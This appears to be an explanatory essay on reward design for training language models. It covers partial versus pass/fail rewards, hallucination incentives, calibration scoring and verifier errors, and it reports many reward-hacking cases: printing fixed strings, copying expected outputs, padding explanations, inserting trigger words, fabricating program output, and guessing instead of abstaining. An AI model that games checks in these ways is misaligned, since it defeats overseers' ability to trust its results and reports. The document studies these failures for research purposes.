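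Rewards for programming tasks can be graded by giving partial credit for code that does not fully work. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Agnostics* while training Qwen3-4B to write in Lua, a less common programming language. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0.2 if it ran without crashing but printed a wrong answer.

The model's responses often introduced a "draft" and then gave a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On held-out problems from the same source, the two models trained with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained on the pass/fail reward. The results on a second benchmark were less clear. The partial-credit models solved 18.6% and 20.2% and the pass/fail model solved 23.0%, but models from two repeat runs without partial credit solved only 19.9% and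 21.6%.

Even a credit as small as 0.2 can do harm. Suppose seven of eight attempts crash and one prints "0". GRPO gives that one a relative score of +2.65, the same score it would give a correct program among seven failures, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.2. Printing "0" therefore scores highest on a hard problem that no attempt solves.

Even without that effect, a fixed string can earn more on average than a serious attempt. The fixed string always earns 0.2. A serious attempt that succeeds with probability *p* and crashes with probability *c* earns *p* + 0.2(1 − *p* − *c*) on average, which is more than 0.2 only if *p* is greater than *c*/4. If serious attempts crash 40% of the time, they have to succeed more than 10% of the time to earn more than the fixed string.

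Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests, the examples printed with a problem. The models learned to copy the expected outputs into their code. In these experiments, the extra level of reward came with a check that a useless program could pass, and the pass/fail reward was safer mainly because it didn't include that check.

Partial credit can cause problems even when it accurately measures partial progress. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which responses gain probability during training. In their basic model, the pressure to increase a response's probability equals its current probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common, mediocre response can therefore gain probability much faster than a rare, excellent one.

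Suppose the best response earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is −0.44. The pressure to make a response more likely is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. This is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the best one, about 26 times less. As the mediocre response becomes dominant, the average approaches 0.8 and the pressure to change approaches zero. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough initially. Giving the mediocre response the lowest reward avoids the delay, even though that reward is wrong. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exactly calculated updates.

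They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the pass/fail reward gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model already met one requirement far more often than the other, it could end up meeting only the easier one under partial credit, while the pass/fail reward let it learn both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. But Shang and colleagues also found cases where partial credit taught both requirements quickly and the pass/fail reward failed, so the starting probabilities are not enough to decide which reward to use.

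### When every attempt scores alike

In GRPO, a model can learn from a pass/fail reward only if some attempts in a group pass and others fail. If all the attempts get the same mark, each reward equals the group average, so their relative scores are all zero. The standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, is also zero, so training programs either skip the group or add a tiny number to the divisor.

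If each of eight independent attempts passes with probability *p*, the chance that all eight get the same mark is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. This is less than 1% when *p* is 50%, but 43% when *p* is 10% or 90%, and 92% when *p* is 1% or 99%. The policy therefore learns almost nothing from very hard or very easy problems. Exact ties are less common with a graded reward, so the policy can still learn from eight failures if their scores differ.

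Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, measured how much this can reduce performance in competitive programming. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 with each of three rewards on the same data, which included the model's own earlier solutions for it to revise. For the squared reward, they ran the tests in order and squared the share passed before the first failure. A program that passes half of the tests before failing gets 0.25, and one that passes nine-tenths gets 0.81. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems.

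| Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Pass/fail | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

The pass/fail reward hardly improved on the untrained model. The two versions contain 167 and 175 problems, so the linear reward's four-point lead over pass/fail is about seven problems in each. Fu and colleagues believe the squared reward did best because it discourages programs that pass only the early tests. The scores fit this explanation, but they don't show that the linear reward led to such hacking.

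What partial credit is given for seems to matter more than whether it is given at all, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the one with Lua. In the Lua experiment, any program that ran could get the 0.2. RefineRL required correct outputs, so a program that always printed "0" would pass the first test only if the answer happened to be 0.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures hacking most directly, because the true reward in its setting is known exactly. A model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and a program can determine which ones settled the decision. The true reward is graded, rising when the explanation cites features that mattered and falling when it cites others. The paper compares training on this reward with training on seven kinds of degraded verifier, for 150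 steps each. Every run started with a true reward of 0.731.

| Verifier | True reward at the end | Features cited, early to late | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, two runs | 0.838 and 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, and 4.0 to 3.8 | 11 and 24 |
| Sufficiency, two runs | 0.667 and 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, and 5.1 to 8.6 | 68 and 51 |
| Decision only (pass/fail) | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 137 |
| Model as judge | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 | 26 |

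The sufficiency verifier gives a graded reward for citing enough features to determine the decision and does not penalize extra ones, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. One explanation late in training cited eight features when three were enough. In the first of the two runs, this verifier's reward reached 0.940 on held-out cases while the true reward fell to 0.667.

The decision-only verifier checks whether the explanation gives the right decision, allow or block, and ignores the reasons. The model almost always got the decision right, so within a few steps every attempt passed, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The policy didn't pad its explanations or learn to improve them, and its true reward ended slightly below where it began.

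Before training, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures how often each verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The sufficiency verifier had a lower error rate than the decision-only verifier, 0.208 against 0.504 (about chance), but its errors did more harm in training. Under the decision-only verifier, most good and bad explanations tied, and ties provide no training signal. The sufficiency verifier ranked some padded explanations above precise ones, which pushed the policy in the wrong direction. Grading alone did not cause the problem, since the model judge also gave graded rewards and did about as well as the exact verifier.

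These runs used one small model, and the pass/fail run had no repeat in the original set. In further experiments with other software and models, the sufficiency verifier always did some harm, but much less. Its runs ended 0.017 to 0.096 below those trained on the exact reward, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The decision-only verifier again gave no signal in most steps, including 113 of 150 in one run. When that run was repeated with a different random seed, the policy's explanations still passed almost every time, but it ended 0.094 below the policy trained on the exact reward, about as far below as the policy that had learned to pad.

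## Incentives that pass/fail scoring creates even when the check is correct

Most of the failures so far depended on a check that missed something, such as the padding in an explanation or a program that ignored its task. A verifier that never errs would pass every right answer and fail everything else, including "I don't know". No model could get a wrong answer past it, but pass/fail scoring can still encourage behaviour the designer doesn't want.

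### Guessing always beats "I don't know"

If a model's best answer to a question is 30% likely to be right, giving it earns an average reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing still has the higher average reward if the chance is 3% or 0.3%, so a model that maximises its average reward never answers "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any beliefs a model might have about the answer. Some response must be right, and if the number of possible responses is finite, at least one has a chance above zero, so giving that response earns more on average than "I don't know".

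"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess would be right about once in 365 times, so under pass/fail scoring, guessing earns a higher average score than not answering, which earns zero.

Kalai and colleagues trace such falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. They argue that hallucinations persist through later training because of how models are scored. Developers compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".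 The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer with factual errors.

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. Suppose in a group of eight attempts, two guess right, four guess wrong and two say "I don't know". GRPO gives each correct guess a relative score of +1.73 and each of the other six attempts −0.58, so training discourages saying "I don't know" as much as guessing wrong.

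Whether guessing counts as reward hacking depends on the designer's goal. If the designer cares only about the number of right answers, guessing does no harm. But many designers would rather have no answer than a wrong one, so their goal distinguishes three outcomes while the reward has only two values. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the designer, a wrong answer −1, and no answer 0. Switching from "I don't know" to a guess that is 30% likely to be right raises the pass rate from 0 to 0.3 but lowers the true value from 0 to −0.4. The reward and the goal are a hackable pair, even though the verifier marks every answer correctly.

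In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models only the questions, then added an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
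| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy, despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Its lower accuracy without the instruction therefore came from declining to answer, not from being less able to answer correctly.

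The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and gave no answer if its two responses disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who chose methods by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. This is good evidence that pass/fail benchmarks discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show how much of these models' guessing came from pass/fail rewards in training.

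### A penalty for wrong answers

Exams have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the designer sets

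*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.2 on average, while one that is 70% likely to be right scores -0.2.

The repair needs a third reward value because two fixed marks force "I don't know" to count as either a pass or a fail. If that mark is a fail, the model should always guess, and if it is a pass, the model should answer only when it is certain. Setting a confidence threshold between these extremes requires a mark between those for right and wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving *t* for "I don't know", 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentives as the penalty.

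The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question. Otherwise, the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model does best. If the rule is stated, answering only when confidence exceeds the threshold is best under every penalty.

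A 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how this could change a developer's choice. When the prompts stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised each of the four models' average scores, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. But users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so good behaviour under a stated rule might not carry over to ordinary conversations.

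### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four models gave fewer answers as the stated threshold rose, but still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard had a negative average score, so it would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" to every question.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports more encouraging results for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model's error rate fell as its confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97. When the instructions gave no confidence threshold for answering, the model tended to decline to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. When they did give one, its decisions varied with both the threshold and its confidence.

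Models responded much less in other tests. In RiskEval, described in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), they declined to answer about as often even as the stated penalty rose. Applying a cut-off to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores, so their confidence contained useful information that their decisions to answer did not reflect.

Training with a penalty has worked better when the penalty is fixed. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, one group put varying thresholds in the prompt during reinforcement learning, and the model's decisions remained insensitive to them. Another found that a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a model with a cut-off applied from outside. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*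 (2026) reports two explanations that earlier researchers gave for such failures. Drawing thresholds from the whole range may make the training signal too noisy, or one model may lack the capacity to learn every level of caution. The paper still aims to train one model for any threshold, using the same three-value reward.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could instead answer every question and say how likely each answer is to be right, so the user can decide whether to rely on it. A pass/fail reward gives the model no reason to report that likelihood honestly, because a right answer earns 1 whether the model calls it certain or a wild guess.

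Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a squared error from the pass/fail reward. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, multiplying out the average gives

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting the true probability, which earns *p*² on average. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model reports 30% confidence, and −0.40 if it reports certainty. Guessing still earns slightly more than "I don't know" with zero confidence, which earns 0, but the low reported confidence now warns the user.

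Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also includes average results on six other benchmarks. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

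| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the confidence term to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while reducing accuracy only slightly. It helped less on other benchmarks, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 percentage points. Asking the model trained with pass/fail rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 to 34 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

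The evidence that pass/fail training damages calibration is weaker. Calibration error fell on HotpotQA, because the model became more accurate while remaining very confident, and rose only on the other benchmarks. In repeats with two other models, the error on those benchmarks stayed at 0.48 for one and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for the other. Pass/fail training seems more likely to leave existing overconfidence uncorrected than to create it.

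The choice of confidence term also matters. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Every answer was wrong, so its calibration was perfect. This is reward hacking without any marking errors, because the model can easily report accurate confidence in an answer that is sure to be wrong.

A logarithmic penalty can have the same effect even when right answers earn 1. Like the squared error, it is smallest for an honest report, but it can outweigh the reward for being right. An honest report earns an average reward of *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below about 65%. On those questions, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence does better because it earns 0.

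Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model predicted the next of five possible outcomes but could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the squared penalty, it kept making valid predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of this problem.

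### How two prizes can reward honesty

Squared error has long been used to pay people for forecasts, but it has a weakness when the payment is money. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 80% likely and receives €1 minus the squared error of the forecast. Reporting 80% earns the most on average, but a forecaster who dislikes risk may prefer a report closer to 50%, because the payment then depends less on the weather. If satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment, for example, the best report is about 74%.

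Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, solve this problem by using only two prizes. The forecaster reports a probability, and the organiser draws a random number. If the squared error of the report turns out to be smaller than that number, the forecaster gets the larger prize, and otherwise the smaller one. When the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a squared error of 0.04 leaves a 96% chance of the larger prize. A forecaster who reports *q* and believes the probability is *p* therefore expects to win with probability

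1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The chance of winning is highest when *q* = *p*. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely has an 84% chance of winning if they honestly report 80%, an 80% chance if they report 100% and a 75% chance if they report 50%. Attitudes to risk no longer matter, because there are only two outcomes. Hossain and Okui show that the rule can work even for people who don't maximise expected utility.

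The two prizes encourage honest reports only because the chance of winning changes gradually with the report. If a fixed pass mark of 0.16 replaces the random number, a forecaster who expects rain can report anything above 60% and win whenever it rains. Reports of 61% and 99% are then equally good, so the report reveals only which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely. With a more lenient pass mark of 0.36, a report of 50% always wins, because its squared error is 0.25 whether or not it rains, so the forecaster can win without revealing even that.

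The same device could discourage guessing while still using only pass and fail. If a verifier passed "I don't know" at random 75% of the time, a model would do best to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. The average rewards would be the same as with a fixed reward of 0.75 for every "I don't know", but noisier. Reinforcement learning already aims to maximize average reward, so a designer would gain little from the lottery. Such lotteries are useful mainly for people who dislike risk.

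Even with people, a correct incentive doesn't guarantee honest reports. In experiments by Hossain and Okui, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the ordinary squared-error payment. But in *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that when participants received clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. This may be partly because small misreports barely affect the chance of winning. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers it by only one percentage point.

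### Pupils near the pass mark

A pass mark can also affect who gets help. Suppose three pupils would score 40, 58 and 80 on a test with a pass mark of 60, and extra teaching would add five points to any of their scores. Helping any of them would raise the average score by the same amount, but only helping the second would raise the number who pass. A school that wants a higher pass rate therefore has an incentive to concentrate on that pupil, even if the test is perfectly accurate. As with the payoffs of 10, 6 and 5, progress that doesn't cross the pass mark earns no credit.

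Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago's public schools. They studied two reforms that held schools accountable for how many pupils reached a proficiency standard: a district programme introduced in 1996 and the national No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in Chicago in 2002. They compared achievement before and after each reform to see which pupils had gained.

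Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged. The evidence for the most advantaged was mixed. The standards differed between grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the choice of standard determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities. Their slides quote a press report in which a teacher describes being told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", and then those who would pass anyway.

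Because this is a comparison over time, other changes in the schools could have affected the results. But students in the middle of the range gained after both reforms, which makes coincidence less likely. How teachers divided their time is inferred from the scores rather than observed directly, though Neal and Schanzenbach cite supporting accounts from other researchers and the press.

Pass/fail training has a similar bias towards problems of middling difficulty. GRPO learns nothing from groups of answers with identical marks, but the bias exists even apart from those groups. Suppose a training step raises the odds of passing by 10% on every problem. The pass rate rises by about 2.4 percentage points on a problem with a 50% pass rate, but by only about half a point on one at 5% or 95%. Developers may add to this bias through their choice of training problems. For their mathematics experiments,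 Damani and colleagues kept only problems that another model solved at most 70% of the time.

The comparison is limited because teachers know the rule and can decide whom to help, while a training algorithm just gets a weaker signal from some problems. Also, a pupil two points below the pass mark may get extra lessons, but a program that fails one test out of a hundred gets the same 0 as one that fails them all. The Chicago results therefore can't predict how large the effect will be in a trained model. But they are a reason to check results separately for easy, medium and hard problems, because a rising overall pass rate can hide a lack of progress on the hardest ones.

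## How false positives and false negatives change what a model learns

With a perfect verifier, a model's incentives come only from the scoring rule. Real verifiers pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones, and their error rate is a poor predictor of how these mistakes affect training. A verifier that passes 15% of wrong answers may only slow learning, or it may produce a model whose answers are almost all wrong but still pass. Much depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that training can reinforce.

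### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier passes a random 90% of right answers and a random 15% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.90 on average and a wrong answer 0.15. Statisticians call the difference between these two pass rates Youden's index, or *J*, which is 0.75 here. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that passes answers by coin toss has a *J* of 0.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If the model solves a problem with probability *s*, that average is 0.15 + 0.75*s*, which leaves:

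- for right answers, 0.90 − (0.15 + 0.75*s*) = 0.75(1 − *s*)
- for wrong answers, 0.15 − (0.15 + 0.75*s*) = −0.75*s*

With a perfect verifier, the results would be 1 − *s* and −*s*, so the errors shrink the signal to three-quarters of its size without changing its direction. The same steps work for any two pass rates, with *J* in place of 0.75.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the average gap between right and wrong answers becomes *J*/σ. If the model solves a problem half the time, the gap in a large group is 1.50, compared with 2.00 under a perfect verifier. If it solves the problem only 10% of the time, the gap is 1.80 compared with 3.33, so the errors remove almost half of the gap. With a perfect verifier, the rewards for a hard problem vary little, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies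 the few passes. False positives make the rewards vary more, which reduces that magnification.

In Rad and colleagues' model of training, the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning:

- If *J* is positive, right answers score higher than wrong ones on average, and accuracy rises.
- If *J* is zero, both score the same on average, and accuracy drifts without improving.
- If *J* is negative, the verifier passes wrong answers more often than right ones, and accuracy falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues call this anti-learning.

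The machine that misread ballots had the same turning point, since *J* is negative when it misreads more than half of them.

Rad and colleagues tested the three regimes by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipping the test verdicts. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

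| *J* | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order, and the change at zero is abrupt. Part of the fall at −0.1 may come from the length limit, because a deteriorating model can write longer responses, and the training software marks any response over the limit as failed.

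With *J* at 0.3, failing right answers did less harm than passing wrong ones. The formula suggests this is because, at a success rate of 13%, the verifier with false negatives passes so few attempts that its standard deviation is small. Its *J*/σ is 1.55, compared with 0.68 for the verifier with false positives. In groups of eight, where the verifier with false negatives often passes nothing, the gaps are 0.75 and 0.60.

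Late in training, when the model is already good, false negatives may become the more harmful error. Rad and colleagues calculate that after *t* steps the failure rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only to 1/*t* if it sometimes rejects one. With false negatives, cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps, instead of about three times.

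The theory also predicts that any verifier with a positive *J* leads to the same final accuracy, though training takes longer when *J* is lower. The experiment can't confirm this, since the runs with noisy verifiers were still behind when training stopped. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With one, accuracy settles where the reward is balanced by the pull toward the reference model, and a lower *J* makes it settle at a lower level. Random errors can therefore lower final accuracy however long training lasts.

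Other experiments mostly fit this account. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on a mathematics benchmark after training with correct marks, and 72.0% when the marks on 40% of the questions were flipped. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though *J* was still 0.4.

In a stranger exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even though *J* was zero. It gained 21.4 percentage points on the same benchmark from purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the benchmark was in the model's earlier training data, since the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

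### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, depend on a property of the response, such as whether it contains a particular word, so a model can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two kinds of error affect training.

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program computed every answer exactly, so they could add one flaw at a time to a perfect verifier and still measure the models' true accuracy. Training lasted 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 questions per step. The table shows accuracy on new questions.

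| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
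| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three types. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but reaches about the same level. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too soon, and in a collapse, it falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, though OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier randomly marked half of the model's correct answers wrong. Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses.

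The "Certainly" flaw led models to open with that word and then solve the sum more or less as before. Once nearly every response contained it, nearly every response passed, so the relative scores were zero and accuracy stopped improving. The "python" flaw instead led models to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up its output. One response gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

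Rad and colleagues' formula can't predict this collapse from *J*. The flawed verifier still passed every right answer, so its *J* could fall to zero as the share of wrong answers it passed approached 100%, but it could not become negative. The formula treats all wrong answers alike, whereas this verifier was more likely to pass a particular kind. Its false-positive rate also started very low, because the untrained model rarely wrote "python".

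A smaller flaw in the verifier can do more harm than a larger one. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier pass near misses both above and below the right answer, accuracy plateaued. When they had it pass near misses on only one side, it passed fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

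Systematic false negatives are less dangerous because a model gets more reward by avoiding them. In an extreme test, the verifier failed every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat words in a way that fooled the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier fails everything in one subject, the model can't learn that subject by changing its style.

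With a correct verifier on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. The "python" flaw still caused collapse on that schedule, and preventing the collapse took a correct verifier on every second step. In most cases the trigger stayed in the responses alongside correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then passed every response, so the model learned nothing from it, but the correct verifier continued to reward accuracy.

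### Predicting which flaws will spread

Whether a trigger causes a plateau or a collapse depends on the behaviour that comes with it. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average group-relative score that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. Suppose four of eight responses are right, so a perfect verifier would give each right response a relative score of +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger phrase that appears in three right responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.5, which becomes −0.5 if it appears in one right response and three wrong ones.

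They trained OLMo separately with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. These four cover the main combinations.

| Phrase that earned a pass | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

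Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. One such phrase, "Reason step by", came from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out, because right answers also earned a pass and usually didn't contain them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first.

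Each phrase was tested in only one run, so the results are better evidence for the overall pattern than for any single phrase. Other results also fit the pattern. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" flaw did it no harm. When the flaw passed wrong answers only half the time, neither main model exploited it.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which of several flaws a model will exploit first. Their measure, exposure, is how often the untrained policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the verifier wrongly accepts it. Suppose a training step uses 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 3% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 4.6 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time earns only about 2.3, even though the verifier accepts a larger share of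 those responses.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, using other language models as verifiers. The patterns included a lone bracket and empty openings such as "Thought process:". In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six. Exposure did not predict what happened afterwards. Once the first pattern filled most groups, its pass rate was only average, and a pattern that passed more often could replace it.

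All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When no other attempt passes, one false pass gets a very large relative score. Its relative score is smaller on easy problems, where many correct answers also pass. These results also depended on the researchers having put the patterns into the model's earlier training data. Without that, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns, and the model exploited none of them within 300 steps.

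### Rising reward and falling correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* divides attempts into correct attempts, incorrect attempts that pass, and rejected attempts. It assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct attempt. If *p* is the pass rate and *q* is the share of passing attempts that are incorrect, the rate of correct attempts is *p*(1 − *q*).

Suppose 60% of attempts pass and 20% of those passes are false, so 48% of attempts are correct. Later, 80% of attempts pass but half of those passes are false, so only 40% of attempts are correct. The reward has risen by a third while correctness has fallen by a sixth. If the false share had stayed at 20%, the extra passes would have raised the share of correct attempts by 16 percentage points, to 64%. The increase in the false share lowered it by 24 points, from 64% to 40%.

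The general condition compares the same two effects at each moment. Correctness falls while reward rises when

*p* × (rate at which *q* grows) > (1 − *q*) × (rate at which *p* grows).

In the example, a pass rate of 0.8 would have left correctness unchanged if 40% of passes had been false. A rising share of false passes therefore makes a model worse only if it rises fast enough to outweigh the gain from passing more often.

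The false share grows for two reasons. Let *g*, *h* and *n* be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase most quickly the log-probability of correct, falsely passed and rejected attempts. If training follows the average reward exactly, the odds that a pass is false rise when

(*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q*|*h* − *g*|² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct attempts over rejected ones also tend to favour false passes over correct attempts. The second term is never negative and grows with the share of passes that are already false. In a simulation with simple policies, reward and correctness both rose when 10% of passes were initially false. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

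### What an audit adds

Nobody can detect false positives from the marks alone, because the two hypothetical worlds have identical marks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* extends this argument to the complete training record, including the model's probabilities, parameters and gradients. Training computes all of these from the prompts, responses and marks, so nobody can use them to tell the two worlds apart either.

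For the same reason, no remedy that uses only the record is guaranteed to work. Suppose passing responses are of two types, A and B, and only one type is correct. A remedy should make the incorrect type rarer. But the record is the same whichever type is correct, so the remedy will do the same thing in both cases. If it suppresses the incorrect responses in one case, it will suppress the correct ones in the other. A KL penalty has this limitation too, because it restricts good and bad changes alike.

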